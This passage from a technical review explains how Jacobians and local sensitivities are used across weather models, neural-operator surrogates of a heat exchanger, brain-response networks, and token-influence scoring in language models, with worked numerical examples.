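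They also estimated how much each observation reduced the forecast error, which requires a correction for curvature. Let e be the squared forecast error, xb the input predicted by an earlier forecast and xa the input actually observed. They use

e(xa) − e(xb) ≈ ½ (xa − xb)·[∇e(xb) + ∇e(xa)],

which averages the gradients at the two inputs. The formula is exact when e is quadratic. For example, let e be the squared margin of the two-input network, and move the input from (1, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.6). The margin falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so e falls by 2. The gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of 3 and the gradient at the end predicts a drop of 1, and their average is correct.

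Each observation's contribution is its term in the dot product. Most types of observation reduced the 12-hour error, but two satellite channels that mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere increased it. A bias in the model can distort these values. GraphDOP's forecasts for northern Canada were a few tenths of a degree too cold, so observations colder than the forecast tended to look harmful even if they were accurate.

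### Improving the initial conditions of GraphCast

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for the change in initial conditions that would most reduce the error of GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, computed the gradient of the error and adjusted the initial conditions slightly to reduce it. They recomputed the gradient after every step, as an iterative attack does. The optimisation began with a two-day forecast and gradually moved to longer ones, because the gradients of long forecasts are hard to follow at first.

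Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the ten-day error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts showed some skill for more than 30 days. Forecasters could not use the method directly because it requires data on the later weather.

The average correction had a coherent large-scale pattern, mainly a stronger overturning circulation in the tropics. This pattern is physically plausible, but it may partly compensate for GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim used the same corrected initial conditions in Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, on the fourth day.

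In their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried to separate errors in the initial conditions from errors in the model. They optimised the initial conditions together with a small correction to GraphCast's weights, and accepted a change to the initial conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. A change that improves both models' forecasts is better evidence of a real error in the initial conditions than one that improves only one model's, although both models learned from the same historical dataset and may share some errors.

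The follow-up also penalised fine-grained noise in the corrections. Weather networks damp such noise in the first forecast step, so J d is nearly zero when d is a noise direction. The noise therefore hardly affects the error, and minimising the error does little to remove it.

### Accurate forecasts with inaccurate derivatives

A network can predict well without responding correctly to small changes in its input. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) cites a study that found unphysical behaviour in the tangent-linear and adjoint models of GraphCast and of NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations. This behaviour was clearest in vertical cross-sections of the atmosphere.

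Errors in a network's sensitivities are hard to measure in a real weather model, because no one knows the atmosphere's exact derivatives. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) instead used Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations with a known tangent-linear model. They trained a small ReLU network to predict the system's state 0.25 time units ahead. The network's typical forecast error was only 0.67%, but its sensitivities could be furthest from the true ones where its forecasts were best.

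A likely reason is that training compares outputs only at states the system visits. In the Lorenz system these states form a thin, butterfly-shaped set, so the training data contain little information about perturbations that leave it. The predicted-against-actual test would not reveal this fault, since it compares the network's derivatives with the same network's outputs. Detecting it requires a reference that does not depend on the network, which Higgs and colleagues computed directly from the Lorenz equations. They point out that for the real atmosphere, the tangent-linear or adjoint model of a physics-based forecast could serve as a reference, but it would have errors of its own.

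### Surrogates for engineering simulations

A surrogate is a fast approximation of a slow physical simulation. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) tested four surrogates of a heat exchanger of the kind studied for nuclear reactors. All four are neural operators, networks that map functions, such as a heat profile, to physical fields. Their 102 inputs are the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. The networks predict pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points, with a typical error of about 1.5%.

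The attack could replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs with any values within one standard deviation of their training averages. It used a gradient-free search, called differential evolution, to find the values that changed the predicted fields most. To explain the results, Roy and colleagues computed the length si of each Jacobian column, which measures how strongly input i affects the whole output. They then defined the effective perturbation dimension as

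d_eff = (Σ si)² / Σ si².

d_eff is 1 if one input has all the influence and 102 if all inputs have equal influence. In the two-input example, the columns have lengths 3 and 2.236, so d_eff is 5.236²/14, or 1.96.

The table gives d_eff and the share of 310 test cases in which the attack changed the output by more than 30% of its original length. The last column gives the largest change found.

| Model | d_eff | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | Largest change |
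|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 62.8% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 38.3% |

These results largely fit the column lengths. POD-DeepONet is the easiest to attack through one input, but changing more inputs hardly helps because the others have almost no influence. S-DeepONet has about four influential inputs, so an attack on three of them nearly always works. In the remaining two models, influence is spread across many inputs, and the success rate rises slowly with the number of inputs changed. Random changes of the same kind succeeded in fewer than 9% of cases for every model.

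Roy and colleagues attribute POD-DeepONet's limited failures partly to its low average column length, 0.0003, compared with 0.0008 to 0.0023 for the others. But this average is misleading because one of the 102 inputs has nearly all the influence, so its column must be about 0.03 long. Calculating √(Σ si²) from the average length and d_eff gives a value between 0.03 and 0.04 for all four models, so POD-DeepONet's sensitive input is not especially weak. Their other explanation is more convincing: the network builds every output from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how far the fields can change.

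Column lengths also don't measure the angles between columns, which determine whether the effects of several inputs add up or cancel. NOMAD and MIMONet have nearly the same d_eff and average column length, but with ten inputs the attack succeeds in 62.3% of cases for NOMAD and 36.1% for MIMONet.

These results show how much damage false sensor readings could do, but they don't show that the surrogates respond incorrectly. The attack compares each new prediction with the original prediction, not with a simulation of the changed inputs. In three of the models, every successful one-input attack changed the fluid's speed or temperature, and such a change would also alter the flow in a real heat exchanger. Running the original simulation on the attacked inputs would show whether the network's new predictions are wrong.

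### Models of brain responses

Vision researchers can use the most sensitive direction to distinguish networks that predict brain responses equally well. McNeal and Ratan Murty compared such networks using brain scans of four people viewing photographs. For each network and brain region, they computed the Jacobian from the image to the predicted responses of 50 voxels, the small volumes in which a scanner measures activity. If two networks rely on the same visual features, their leading right singular vectors should be similar.

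For ordinary networks, the cosine between these vectors was close to zero, as expected for unrelated directions. The leading vector can be unstable when the two largest singular values are close, but McNeal and Ratan Murty also found little overlap between the subspaces spanned by the 50 singular vectors. One-step perturbations made for one ordinary network had little effect on the others.

Adversarially trained networks overlapped more with one another, and their perturbations transferred better. However, these networks all had the same architecture, ResNet-50, which could account for some of the similarity. Comparing adversarially trained networks that have different architectures would be a stronger test.

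The perturbations for adversarially trained networks were also easier to interpret. Those that changed the predicted response of a face-responsive brain area made parts of the image look more or less like a face. For ordinary networks, the perturbations looked like noise or were invisible. But McNeal and Ratan Murty chose each perturbation's size to produce the same effect, so the adversarially trained networks received much larger ones, which may explain part of the contrast. The study also did not measure how people's brains respond to the altered images, so the brain's sensitivity to these directions remains a prediction.

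### Directions between words

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, a model from Meta, an embedding has 3,072 numbers. We can differentiate the output with respect to these numbers and find the direction to which it is most sensitive as usual. But the vocabulary has a limited number of tokens, so a small step in that direction almost always leads to a point that represents no token.

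Choosing the real token with the best linear forecast can also fail, because replacing a token is usually a large step. Suppose the input (1, 0.5) of the two-input network is the embedding of a word, and the only other words are at (0.2, −0.6) and (1, 2). The most sensitive direction for lowering the margin is (−0.949, 0.316), and the steps to both words are more than 70 degrees away from it. By the linear forecast, the first word would lower the margin by 1.3 and the second by 1.5, so the second looks better. In fact, the first lowers the margin by 0.9 and the second raises it by 0.5.

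In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) decoded singular vectors by finding the tokens with the nearest embeddings. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", some input directions matched words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", while others had no clear connection to it.

However, these singular vectors came from what Golden calls the detached Jacobian, which is computed by holding parts of the network, such as the attention weights, constant at their values for the prompt. Multiplying the embeddings by this matrix reproduces the model's output almost exactly, but only for that prompt. For example, if y = x·s(x), where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), then s and y are both 0.731 at x = 1. Holding s constant gives a slope of 0.731, but the true slope is 0.928 because s also changes with x. The detached Jacobian can therefore help explain how the model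 computes an output, but its singular vectors are not the directions of greatest sensitivity.

### Measuring the influence of each token

If the direction itself has no readable meaning, we can still use the size of its effect. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, give each token in a prompt an influence score. Let y be the model's final hidden state, from which it computes the probabilities of the next token, and let Jt be the Jacobian of y with respect to the embedding of token t. The score is

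influence of token t = ‖vᵀJt‖2,

where v is a chosen direction in the space of y. By the dual-norm formula, this is the largest first-order change in v·y per unit of change in the token's embedding. One backward pass gives the scores for every token.

Liu and colleagues propose three choices of v:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the output weights of one possible next token, so the score measures the effect on that token's logit.
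- **Fisher Scope** uses the change in y that most alters the whole probability distribution. This is the leading eigenvector of Wᵀ(diag(p) − p pᵀ)W, where W contains the output weights and p the predicted probabilities.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of y itself. A longer y multiplies every logit by the same factor, which makes the prediction more confident.

To test the scores, they replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German to English. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the best of the three scopes did significantly better than the best established method. Of the other two, one was inconclusive, and in the other an established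 method, integrated gradients, did better.

Comparing the best of three new methods with the best of the older ones is slightly biased towards the new methods. But Fisher Scope alone had a better average than the older methods in 11 of the 12 combinations, though only by about 1% to 7%. All the gradient methods did far better than removing random tokens. On the last-word task with the smallest Llama model, the score for the size of the fall was 0.26 for removing random tokens, 1.28 for the best older method and 1.32 for Fisher Scope.

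These results support using local derivatives to rank tokens, even though replacing an embedding with zeros is a large change. They don't show that the derivatives predict the size of the effect. Scores can be high for the first few tokens of a prompt regardless of the tokens' meaning, because language models often direct a lot of attention to them. Liu and colleagues found this when a model continued a random series of numbers. A high score for one of these tokens therefore needs a separate check, such as replacing the token and running the model again.
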